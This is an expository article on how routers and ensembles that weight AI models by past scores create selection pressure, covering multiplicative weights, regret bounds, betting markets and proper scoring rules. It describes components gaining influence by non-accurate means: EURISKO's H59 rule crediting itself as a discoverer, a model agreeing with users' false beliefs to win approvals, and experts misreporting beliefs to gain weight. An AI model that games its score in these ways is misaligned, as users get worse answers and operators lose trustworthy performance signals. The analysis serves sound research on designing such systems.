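# Influence-seeking pressure in routers and ensembles that weight models by past performance

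## Systems that give more say to models with a good record

Many AI systems use several models to answer one question. Some pick a single model out of a pool, some let all the models vote, and some draw a batch of answers and keep one. These systems often give more say to models that have scored well before. This usually helps, but it also creates selection pressure, because repeated reweighting favors any trait that raises a model's score, whether or not that trait makes the answers more accurate.

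EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, is an early and unusually clear example. It searched for new concepts, and for new heuristics (rules of thumb for finding concepts), in fields including set theory, chip design and a naval war game. Each rule and concept had a Worth, a number between 0 and 1000. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that, other things being equal, the program gave priority to running rules with higher Worth, so those rules had more influence over what happened next.

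EURISKO's Worth ratings mostly worked as intended. In the war game, the energy gun started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to withstand it. But H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO itself produced, quickly climbed to 999. Lenat's group were excited and could not see at first what made it so good. They watched it run and found that whenever a conjecture of high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984) wrote in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the rule "performed no useful function". Preventing this was hard because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard in it. Lenat settled on adding a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

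The energy gun lost Worth because a simulator kept producing defeats, whereas H59 gained Worth from a list of authors that any rule could write to. The program generated variants of its rules and favoured those that scored well; nobody designed H59 to cheat. The evidence for the episode is thin, about a paragraph from Lenat and another from Johnson. It may now be possible to check it, since EURISKO's source code turned up in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since got the program running.

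### Four ways to combine models

Current systems use language models where EURISKO used rules. From here on, "component" means any model, agent or expert whose outputs a larger system selects or combines.

A router sends each query to only one model in a pool and returns that model's answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the router as a layer separate from the models it selects among. A router may choose based on the query alone, or also consider each model's price, speed and speciality, or feedback from earlier use. For example, the router described in *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) turns each request into 424 numbers that capture its form and meaning, uses them to predict the reward each of ten models would earn, and sends the request to the model with the highest predicted reward.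 The reward is a quality score minus penalties for price, delay and failures such as malformed output. Consumer products, including OpenAI's GPT-5, also use routers.

A weighted ensemble puts the same query to every component. A formula then adds up the answers, counting each component's answer by its weight, and the answer with the largest total comes out. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, put the contrast well: a router decides whom to ask, an ensemble whom to believe. (Usage varies. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) counts routing as one more kind of ensemble.)

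The standard weight for components that err independently is the logarithm of their odds of being right. On a question with two possible answers, a component that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.20 for a component that is right nine times in ten and 0.41 for one that is right six times in ten, so the strong component outvotes five weak ones combined. Rozza and colleagues tested nine small models on a benchmark of 1,560 questions and found that weighting the models instead of counting them equally added 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

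A mixture of agents, the design proposed in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), combines models' answers as text. Several "proposer" models answer the query, the next layer of models receives all their answers as additional context, and a final model, the aggregator, writes the user's answer. The default setup had six open models in three layers. The prompt includes a warning to each model that some of the answers it receives may be biased or wrong. No stored weight sets how much an answer counts, so its effect depends on how the next model interprets it.

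In best-of-n, a single model answers the same query n times, a scorer rates the answers, and the user sees the one with the highest rating (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*). The scorer is often a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer. The competition is between answers from the same model, which is how *When Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes best-of-n from systems in which a judge picks among answers by different models.

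### Which systems remember

A track record is a component's accumulated scores from earlier rounds, and online routers keep one. In one mode, OrcaRouter updates its estimate of the chosen model after every request. In its frozen mode, it keeps using the estimates from training without updating them. According to *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026), many existing routers work only this way.

An online router's record is incomplete because the router gets a result only for the model it chose, which is called bandit feedback. Sending every query to all K models would multiply the bill by K. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which the system can get feedback on only a small part of its queries. Some routers also deliberately give older results less weight. At one setting of Taberner-Miller's router, a result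 from 333 requests ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

Weighted ensembles often keep a record too, but the jury of Rozza and colleagues estimates its weights once and then freezes them. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes an ensemble that uses a multiplicative rule to give more weight to forecasters with smaller past losses. In one test, the system left half the weight on a harmful forecaster until the first outcomes arrived at step 96, then cut that weight to zero.

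*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system that keeps a credibility score for each agent across queries. Every agent can start at 0.5. After each answer, the team receives a reward or a penalty, which has a larger effect on the scores of agents that contributed more.

Standard best-of-n and standard mixtures of agents keep no record between queries, but past performance can still affect them. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the models for a mixture partly by their past win rates, which uses a record once, at the design stage. Past performance has a more important effect through training. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) trains a model for use with best-of-n, and only the model's highest-scoring attempts contribute to the update. The scorer's choices in one round thus shape what the model writes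 in the next, so past scores affect later answers even though best-of-n itself stores none of them.

### Influence, measured score and accuracy

A component's influence is how much it determines the system's final output. It can come through the component's weight, its share of the queries, or its effect on other components. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure something similar, which they call contribution. When the agents work separately, they compute how much the team's reward changes when one agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others' answers, and take a weighted average (the Shapley value, from game theory). This is impractical when the agents talk to each other, so a judge model reads the conversation and estimates which agents influenced which others.

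The measured score is the number the system records as performance, such as correctness on a test, a user's approval or a judge's rating. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, an output matches the truth, whether or not anyone can check. The two can differ even in a careful design. Rozza and colleagues estimate the reliability of each model in their jury only from patterns of agreement among the models, and they state that these estimates need not equal the models' true chances of being right.

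An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. On 20 of the questions the user holds a false belief, and each model answers 16 of these correctly and repeats the user's mistake on the other 4. Users approve of whatever agrees with them on these 20 questions. On the remaining 80, each model gets 64 right, and users approve of the correct answers. Each model therefore receives 64 + 4 = 68 approvals. Model A then changes so that it agrees with the user on all 20.

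| | Correct answers | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A before the change | 80 | 68 |
| A after the change | 64 | 84 |
| B throughout | 80 | 68 |

A router that relies on approvals will move its queries to A. A then has a higher measured score and more influence than before, but it is wrong more often. If the router splits its queries evenly at first, the system answers 72 in 100 correctly just after the change, and 64 once every query goes to A.

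### Where the pressure comes from

The router in this example would behave the same way whatever made A agreeable, but the cause matters a good deal to anyone who wants to prevent the result.

The drift may come from selection among fixed components. If both versions of A had been in the pool from the start and neither had ever changed, the router would still have drifted towards the agreeable one, even if nobody intended it. Best-of-n is the clearest example, because the model that writes the answers does not change. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) contains a proof about such a case. Suppose a system accepts only answers that state at least a certain confidence, on a task where the true chance of success is lower than that. Suppose also that, among the accepted answers, the scorer never rates a more confident one below a less confident one. Picking the top-rated answer then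 worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, even if the ratings contain no noise. The second assumption is a strong one.

Selection can also work as intended. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions on the model and the scorer, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a rival in a pairwise comparison. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when the scorer is flawed, a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the flaw.

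Adaptation is a different route, in which components change in response to what gets chosen. Either training feeds the choices back into the model, or the model's maker watches which outputs win and adjusts the product. The model doesn't have to represent the router or have goals concerning it. Taberner-Miller notes that providers silently update the models behind their interfaces, and that quality shifts as a result. The pool of models in real service is therefore not fixed, but this doesn't show that any provider has tuned a model to win traffic from routers.

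Deliberate strategy requires more of the component, which must take the selection rule into account and choose its output to gain future influence. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent a reputation, a running average of its scores, which affects how likely the agent is to receive later tasks. An agent that maximises its long-run payoff therefore has reason to improve its reputation. The paper presents this as an incentive to behave well, which is true as long as the score rewards good behaviour and little else.

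Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from their agents "to prevent strategic gaming", but their experiments don't test for such gaming. The adversarial agents followed prompts to slip in subtle errors, and nothing in the setup had them try to build up credibility. The method worked against these adversaries, raising the accuracy of one set of agents on grade-school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5% when three of the five agents in the team were adversarial.

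### The question

When does giving a component more weight for its past score raise the whole system's accuracy, lower it, or leave it unchanged?

For a router with fixed components the arithmetic is short. The system's accuracy is the average of the components' accuracies, each counted by its share of the queries. If a share d of the queries moves from B to A, the system's accuracy changes by

d × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B),

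with both accuracies taken on the queries that move. The measured score appears nowhere in this expression. It decides only which way the queries go. Reweighting therefore helps when the component with the better score is also the more accurate one on those queries, does nothing when the two are equally accurate, and does harm when the order is reversed. In the example half the queries moved to a component that was 16 points less accurate, which cost the system 8 points.

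In an ensemble, changing the weights matters only if it changes the outcome of some vote, and giving an accurate model more weight may add little if it makes the same errors as the other models. The log-odds rule assumes that errors are independent, which may well be false for models with similar training.

Published results tend to come from the favourable case, where the quality score closely matches accuracy. OrcaRouter answered 75.54% of a public benchmark's questions correctly, against 70.27% for always using the best single model, though at ten times the cost per query. For that test, it was trained on quality scores from benchmark grading. In production, Bao and colleagues write, the scores come from an operator-defined validator, a judge model or user feedback, and how accurate these are will vary between deployments.

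## How multiplicative weights shifts influence between models

A router or ensemble that tracks its models' performance needs a rule for turning scores into weights. The rule that theorists understand best is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each model's weight every round by a factor that depends on the model's score. Researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered it independently, as Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) recount in their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*. Under this rule, one can calculate exactly which traits gain weight in a round, and by how much.

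### The algorithm

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) starts with a pool of programs that each answer the same yes-or-no question. Every program begins with a weight of 1. The system adds up the weight behind "yes" and the weight behind "no" and goes with the larger total. Whenever the system's answer is wrong, it multiplies the weight of each program that was wrong by a fixed number below 1. If that number is zero, those programs drop out, and a pool without a perfect program may eventually be empty. If the number is above zero, they lose influence but stay in the pool.

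Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the idea from right-or-wrong answers to losses of any size within fixed limits. They introduce it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends place the bets, splitting the money according to how well each friend is doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, works as follows when higher scores are better:

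1. Give each of the n components a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights become shares that add up to 1.
3. Combine the components' outputs according to their shares, or pick one component at random with probability equal to its share.
4. Record a score s between 0 and 1 for every component.
5. Multiply each component's weight by exp(η × s) and go back to step 2.

The learning rate η (eta) sets how much one round changes the weights. At η = 0.1, a component that scores 1 gains about 10.5% in weight relative to one that scores 0. Freund and Schapire write the rule with losses instead of scores. Using a loss of 1 − s produces the same shares, because the extra factor is the same for every component and cancels in step 2.

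A component's weight relative to the others depends only on its total score so far. The order of the scores makes no difference, so a component can keep its influence long after it stops doing well.

Step 4 requires a score for every component. A router with bandit feedback sees only one of these scores and has to estimate the rest, and its guarantees are weaker.

### What the regret bound covers

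Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single component in hindsight. For losses between 0 and 1, a bound that Arora and colleagues give for Hedge implies that after T rounds

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side 2√(T ln n). With ten models and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303 points, or 0.03 per round, and the average per round goes to zero as T grows. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, rising only to 429 points with a hundred models.

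The proof tracks the total weight, written in terms of losses. The total starts at n and shrinks each round. It shrinks more when the system's average loss is high, because more of the weight was on components that did badly. If L is the system's total loss, the total weight after T rounds is at most n × exp(−ηL + η²T). It is also at least the weight of the best component, which is exp(−η × its total loss). Combining these two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound.

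This argument holds wherever the losses come from, even if the components all make the same mistakes or an adversary chooses the losses each round after looking at the current weights. The bound still holds on average if the system picks a component at random. A system that always follows the weighted majority does worse. It may make about twice as many mistakes as the best component, because an adversary who knows the weights can make the heavier side wrong every time.

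The same generality limits the bound's usefulness. The loss in the theorem is whatever number the system records. If that number is the share of users who disapprove of an answer, the theorem guarantees that the system will be nearly as popular as its most popular component, but guarantees nothing about how often the system is right. When components can also report something other than what they believe, *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) calls a guarantee about the losses of their reports "not immediately meaningful".

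### Which traits gain weight

Let z be any trait that one can put a number on, such as a model's accuracy, the length of its answers or how persuasive they are. The system's average of z, with each component counted by its share, is what a user meets on average from a router that picks models in proportion to weight. After one update, a component with share p has the new share p × exp(ηs) / E[exp(ηs)], where E means the average over components at their old shares. Subtracting the old average of z from the new one gives

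change in average z = Cov(z, exp(ηs)) / E[exp(ηs)].

Cov is the covariance, again at the old shares. It is positive when components with a lot of the trait tend to score above average, and negative when they tend to score below. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, and the formula becomes

change in average z ≈ η × Cov(z, s).

A trait such as persuasiveness therefore becomes more prominent in the system's output to the extent that it correlates with the measured score, even if it doesn't cause the score. If the model that users like best also happens to use a lot of semicolons, the system's output will contain more semicolons as that model gains weight. Such coincidental correlations are common in a small pool. With only two models, every trait on which they differ becomes more or less prominent unless their scores are equal.

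The formula also shows when reweighting lowers accuracy. Write the measured score as s = a + e, where a is the component's accuracy and e is the scorer's error, positive when the scorer overrates the component. Then

change in average accuracy ≈ η × [Var(a) + Cov(a, e)].

Var(a), the variance of accuracy across the pool, is never negative, so a scorer whose errors are unrelated to accuracy still raises accuracy on average, even if the errors are large. Accuracy falls only when the scorer overrates the less accurate models by enough to outweigh Var(a). With two models, it falls only if the scorer overrates the worse one by more than the gap in accuracy between them.

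This condition gets easier to meet as the models in a pool become more alike. If all of them are about equally accurate, Var(a) is close to zero and a slight bias in the scorer determines which one gains the most weight. The pool's accuracy then changes little whichever model that is, but other traits, such as flattery, can still change a great deal.

### The likeness to natural selection

Biologists know this formula as half of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) sets out both halves:

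change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w × Δz]/w̄.

Here w is fitness, w̄ is its average, and Δz is how much the trait changes between parent and offspring. In multiplicative weights, exp(ηs) takes the place of fitness. While the models stay fixed, Δz is zero and the second term disappears. It returns when developers retrain or retune the models between rounds. The first term therefore corresponds to selection among fixed models and the second to adaptation by models that change, and a system can undergo both at once.

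The update has the same form as replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection. In the discrete version, a type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares this to Bayes' rule, where the new probability of a hypothesis is likewise its old probability times the likelihood of the evidence, divided by the average likelihood.

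*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) proves that Bayesian updating concentrates on the hypotheses that do best in the long run, much as selection drives a population towards its fittest types and reduces its diversity. Nearly all of its main results also hold for multiplicative weights with other loss functions, if the average loss per round converges.

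Unlike evolution, in which mutation keeps supplying new variants, the basic algorithm only reshuffles weight among the components it was given. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that evolution matches Bayes' rule only in infinite populations without mutation, and that many processes share the form of Bayes' rule without being Bayesian inference. So a component's weight is the probability that it is the right one only if exp(ηs) is a likelihood, and a user's approval is not one.

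Fitness may also depend on the rest of the population. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) notes that this dependence has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. An AI model's score can likewise depend on the other models. If users compare two answers side by side, a model's approval depends on which rivals it is compared with. The regret bound still holds, since it allows the losses to depend on the weights, but there may be no single best model for the weights to converge on.

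### Two models and two scores

Suppose a router has two models. Model A is right 80% of the time, and users approve of 70% of its answers. Model B is right 70% of the time, and users approve of 75% of its answers, perhaps because it agrees with them more often. The router starts with equal weights and picks a model for each query with probability proportional to its weight. For simplicity, it gets the ratings users would have given both answers. It updates the weights using approval as the score and a learning rate of 0.1.

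B beats A by 0.05 a round on average. B's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of B's weight to A's, therefore rise by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a round. (*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) calls log-odds the natural coordinates for such processes, because shares must add up to 1 whereas log-odds can take any value.) After 100 rounds B's log-odds are 0.5, which gives it 62% of the weight. After 1,000 rounds they are 5, which gives it 99%. If the score is correctness instead, A beats B by 0.10 a round, so B's log-odds fall at twice the rate they rose.

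| Rounds | B's share, approval as score | System accuracy | B's share, correctness as score | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 62% | 73.8% | 27% | 77.3% |
| 500 | 92% | 70.8% | 0.7% | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 70.1% | under 0.01% | 80.0% |

In both runs, the algorithm performs well on the score it is given. With approval as the score, the system collects only about 7 fewer approvals over the 1,000 rounds than it would have by using B every time, which is very low regret. But it gives about 86 fewer correct answers than it would have by using A every time.

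The decline would be hard to notice as it happened, because by the covariance formula accuracy falls by only about 0.0125 percentage points in the first round. A lower learning rate only slows the decline. At η = 0.01, the system takes 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000 to reach the same point.

These figures use average scores, but luck matters a lot early on. If each approval is an independent yes-or-no vote, A is still ahead after 100 rounds in about one in five runs. After 1,000 rounds, A is still ahead in fewer than one in a hundred runs.

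### Bettors and their money

A betting market shifts money between bettors in a very similar way. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market in shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the share price works as a forecast. Every bettor follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, given their beliefs. A bettor who gives the event probability p when the price is m stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it if p is above m, and bets against it if p is below m.

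The price m at which supply meets demand is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After the result, the wealth of a bettor who gave the event probability p is multiplied by p/m if the event happened, or by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it did not. Bayes' law gives the same update if we treat each bettor's share of the wealth as the probability that this bettor is right.

Suppose two bettors each have half the money. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, the other 50%, and the price is $0.65. The first stakes 43% of their wealth on the event, and the second stakes 23% of theirs against it. If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with 0.5 × 0.80/0.65 = 62% of all the money, and their belief will have more weight in the next price.

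A bettor's wealth corresponds to a model's weight, and the market price corresponds to the ensemble's output. Wealth is updated by multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, where a bettor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With this score, a much stronger bound holds. If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total loss never exceeds the best bettor's by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds they play. The proof is short and uses the fact that no bettor's wealth can exceed the total wealth in the market.

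Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 bettors whose beliefs about an event's probability were random and never changed. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who had put its probability near two thirds. Although no bettor had learned anything, the market price moved as a single Bayesian's estimate would have.

Money flows to accurate bettors in this market because payouts depend on the event's outcome, not on a judge's opinion. The model assumes, though, that bettors stake according to their true beliefs and ignore their own effect on the price. It also gives bettors a second source of influence besides wealth. Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and the price then weights each bettor's belief by wealth times that fraction. Of two bettors with equal wealth, the more confident one stakes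 a larger fraction and so moves the price more, regardless of their track records.

### Do markets select accurate beliefs?

Economists have long argued that markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs. This claim is called the market selection hypothesis and is associated with Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. When two traders disagree, wealth tends to move to the more accurate one. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two Kelly bettors with equal wealth estimate it at 70% and 80%. If the event happens in 70 of 100 rounds, the first bettor ends up about 17 times as rich as the second.

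The hypothesis requires that traders can bet on every outcome that matters and that at least some of them can arrive at the truth. The proofs also tend to assume that traders live forever.

Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, dropped that last assumption. Traders in their model bet on a signal whose true probability is the unweighted average of all living traders' beliefs, while the market price weights those beliefs by wealth. Each trader learns from recent signals. When a trader dies, a newcomer with a random belief and a standard starting wealth replaces them. Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million traders over 300 years, with a life expectancy of 50 years. For much of that time the price implied a probability within 1% of the true one, but at some points it was off by more than 15%.

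The richest traders in this market are people who made bold bets and got lucky. If everyone lived forever, these traders' errors would eventually ruin them. But traders die, so the lucky ones set the price while they last, and many traders with better beliefs die before their beliefs pay off. Bouchaud and Farmer consider this turnover essential to the result. They consider the signal's dependence on opinion secondary, though it is the stranger assumption.

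Pools of AI models have turnover too, since companies release new models and update old ones. In the two-model example, the lower-scoring model was ahead after 100 rounds about one time in five. A router that replaced its models every 100 rounds would therefore often reward luck. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and it depends on how much weight a new model starts with and how fast the weights change.

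*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies which ways of learning survive in a market by comparing two kinds of investor. A Bayesian investor starts with a list of hypotheses about how likely each outcome is and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. A no-regret investor adjusts its bets with an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, and doesn't need the right hypothesis to do so. The paper shows that the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant that depends on their starting wealth. An investor therefore keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

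This is a much harsher test than the usual regret bound. A Bayesian whose list of models includes the true one has expected regret that never exceeds a fixed constant. A no-regret investor's total regret keeps growing, though very slowly, so it ends up with nothing when it competes against such a Bayesian.

But the Bayesian loses its advantage if every hypothesis on its list is even slightly wrong. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, and a no-regret investor eventually takes over, though this can take many rounds. In one simulation, the true probability of an outcome was 70% and the closest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list was 80%. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the million-round run, the no-regret investor held nearly all the wealth almost all the time.

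Under multiplicative weights, gains compound, so a model with a small but lasting lead in average score ends up with nearly all the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts with the same weight as a rival but has an approval rate one percentage point higher will hold more than 99.9% of their combined weight after 10,000 rounds. Even a small bias in the scorer can therefore decide which model ends up with the influence, if the bias persists.

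Compounding also makes the weights slow to reverse. Easley and colleagues prove that a single change in the true probabilities can cause a Bayesian investor regret proportional to the length of the run, even when the investor's hypotheses included the new probabilities from the start. To prevent this, they add a small amount to every hypothesis's weight after each update, so that none gets too close to zero. Littlestone and Warmuth had already proposed a version of their algorithm that never lets a weight fall below a threshold. In the two-model example, if B had led for 10,000 rounds and users then came to prefer A by the same margin, A would need another 10,000 rounds to match B's weight. If the router never let a model's share drop below 1%, A would need about 920 rounds.

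## When a model can gain weight by misreporting what it believes

The regret bound for multiplicative weights covers only what components report. If a component can gain weight by reporting something it doesn't believe, the bound can hold while the system's forecasts get worse. Whether misreporting increases a component's influence depends on how the system scores reports and what kind of influence the component seeks.

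Research on this question mostly concerns "experts" who give probabilities for yes-or-no events. These experts could be people or AI models. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of pollsters. In 2017, the website FiveThirtyEight gave pollsters with good records more weight in its election forecasts and published pollster ratings, so a pollster with a bad rating could lose business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also cite weather forecasters who announce a 25% chance of rain when the real chance is 5%, because people dislike unexpected rain.

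### Belief, report and weight

In this model, each expert forms a belief b, the probability it gives to the event, and then reports a probability p, which may differ from b. The system makes a forecast from the weighted reports. Once the outcome is known, the system multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the expert's report and the outcome. Each expert chooses the report that maximises its expected weight, given b.

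Suppose the system uses absolute loss, which is the distance between the report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. An expert with belief b who reports p expects a loss of

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

This is linear in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless b is one half. An expert with a belief of 0.49 expects a loss of 0.49 + 0.02p and does best by reporting 0. Reporting 0.49 honestly would raise its expected loss by less than 0.01, but the misreport moves its forecast by 49 percentage points.

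If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the average of the two beliefs is 0.745, which clearly favours the event. But the experts report 0 and 1, so with equal weights the average report is 0.5 and the system has to break a tie.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Quadratic loss, the square of the distance between report and outcome, is strictly proper. Its expected value is

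b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The expert can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if the expert reports its true belief. If that belief is 0.49, its expected loss is now about 0.25 if it reports honestly and 0.49 if it reports 0.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a weight update is truthful exactly when the factor it multiplies by is a proper scoring rule. An expert's expected new weight is its current weight times the expected factor. Since the expert can no longer change its current weight, it picks the report with the highest expected factor, and under a proper scoring rule that is by definition the honest report. The standard update with quadratic loss is truthful because its factor, 1 − η(p − outcome)², is a proper scoring rule. It also resists collusion by experts who can share weight among themselves, because a group's expected weight is the sum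 of its members' expected weights.

The factor that multiplies a model's weight has to be proper, and using a proper loss doesn't guarantee that it is. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) points out that the exponential update used in Hedge is not proper even with quadratic loss. The distortion is small. At η = 0.1, a model that believes an event is 80% likely does best by reporting about 81%.

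Bayes' rule encourages much worse misreporting. It multiplies a forecaster's weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. That factor equals 1 − |p − outcome|, which is the absolute-loss update with η = 1, so a forecaster who maximises expected weight will report 0 or 1. The Kelly bettors in the previous section avoid this because they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

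The choice of loss matters even if no model is strategic. Suppose two fixed models forecast events that each have an 80% chance of happening. One always reports 80% and the other always reports 100%. Under absolute loss, the honest model loses 0.32 per event on average and the exaggerating model loses 0.20, so the exaggerating model gains weight. Under quadratic loss, the averages are 0.16 and 0.20, so the honest model gains weight.

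### What absolute loss costs

A system could use quadratic loss to set its weights, but if the aim is a low absolute loss, it would then reward experts for something slightly different. This was a practical concern because FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss at the time.

Keeping the standard absolute-loss update is worse. Suppose one expert always reports 0 and another always reports 1, and an adversary makes every outcome the opposite of the system's forecast. After 100 rounds the system has lost 100 points. Exactly one expert is wrong each round, so the better one has made at most 50 wrong reports. But these experts round their beliefs to 0 or 1, so when one reports wrongly, its actual belief may have been very close to 50%, which loses only about 0.5 points. The better expert's beliefs then lose at most about 25 points, a quarter of the system's loss.

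The table gives the worst-case results for absolute loss over long runs. "Randomised" means the system may answer yes or no at random, with probabilities that depend on the weighted reports.

| Experts | System | Worst-case loss, as a multiple of the best expert's true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Standard rule, deterministic | 2 |
| Honest | Standard rule, randomised | 1 |
| Strategic | Standard rule, deterministic | at least 4 |
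| Strategic | Spherical rule, deterministic | between 2.2 and 2 + √2 (about 3.41) |
| Strategic | Quadratic rule, randomised | at most 2.62 |

The spherical rule, another proper scoring rule, divides the probability p that the expert gave to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The randomised system in the last row outputs yes with a probability equal to the weighted average report, but rounds that average to 0 or 1 if it is within 0.382 of either.

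A randomised system's average regret goes to zero when experts are honest, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm can achieve this with strategic experts and absolute loss. The result covers every truthful weight update, and untruthful ones that meet mild conditions on how experts' reports depend on their beliefs.

The argument about truthful updates that treat yes and no alike starts with an expert who always reports 50%. This expert has the same absolute loss as one who is always certain and is right half the time. But a strictly proper rule has to give the cautious expert more weight, or an expert who really believed 50% would have no reason to say so. Experts with the same absolute loss can therefore end up with different weights. An adversary can let the cautious expert build up weight and then make it confidently wrong repeatedly while the system keeps following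 it.

These are worst cases, and the rules may do better on ordinary data. In a simulation with ten experts who drifted between well-informed and badly informed states, the truthful rules had about 1.02 times the best expert's loss after 10,000 rounds. The standard rule's ratio levelled off between 1.15 and 1.2, and was still 1.14 after 200,000 rounds.

### Competing for selection

Doubling every expert's weight would leave the system's forecasts unchanged, so raw weight is an odd goal for an expert. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, assume instead that each expert wants a larger share of the total weight, which is its chance of selection in the next round. Under this assumption, the standard algorithm no longer ensures that experts do best by reporting their true beliefs, even with quadratic loss.

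Dividing by the total weight can reward an expert for exaggerating its disagreement with the majority. Suppose ten experts have equal weights. Nine report that an event certainly won't happen, and the tenth assigns it a 50% chance. If the event happens, the nine lose a lot of weight and the total shrinks, so any weight the tenth expert keeps gives it a larger share. Scoring well in that case therefore matters more to its expected share, and its best report is above 50%: about 52% at η = 0.1 and 62% at η = 0.5.

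Freeman and colleagues fix this with an update that needs no division:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)).

The average weights each expert's loss by its share. For example, suppose two experts with equal shares report probabilities of 80% and 20% for an event, and it happens. Their quadratic losses are 0.04 and 0.64, with an average of 0.34. At η = 0.1, the first expert's share rises to 51.5% and the second's falls to 48.5%.

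The increases and decreases in share cancel, so the shares still add up to 1. An expert's new share falls linearly with its own loss, so to maximise its expected share it has to minimise its expected loss. Under a proper loss, that means reporting honestly.

The idea comes from betting pools in which each player's payout depends on how they did relative to the others. Each expert stakes only a fraction η of its share every round, because if it staked everything, one bad forecast could nearly wipe it out, and it might take a long time to recover. The regret is at most 2√(T ln n), the same bound given earlier for Hedge. In tests on a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, the truthful algorithms had almost the same regret as the standard ones, although Hedge can do better when the designer tunes it for quadratic loss.

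Bandit feedback makes honesty harder to secure. To compensate for unobserved losses, a system usually divides the chosen expert's loss by the probability of choosing that expert. If the system picks an expert 1% of the time, it multiplies that expert's loss by 100, which makes the estimate right on average. But an estimate that large could make a share negative in the update above. The bandit version by Freeman and colleagues therefore makes some of its choices uniformly at random, so that no expert's probability gets too small.

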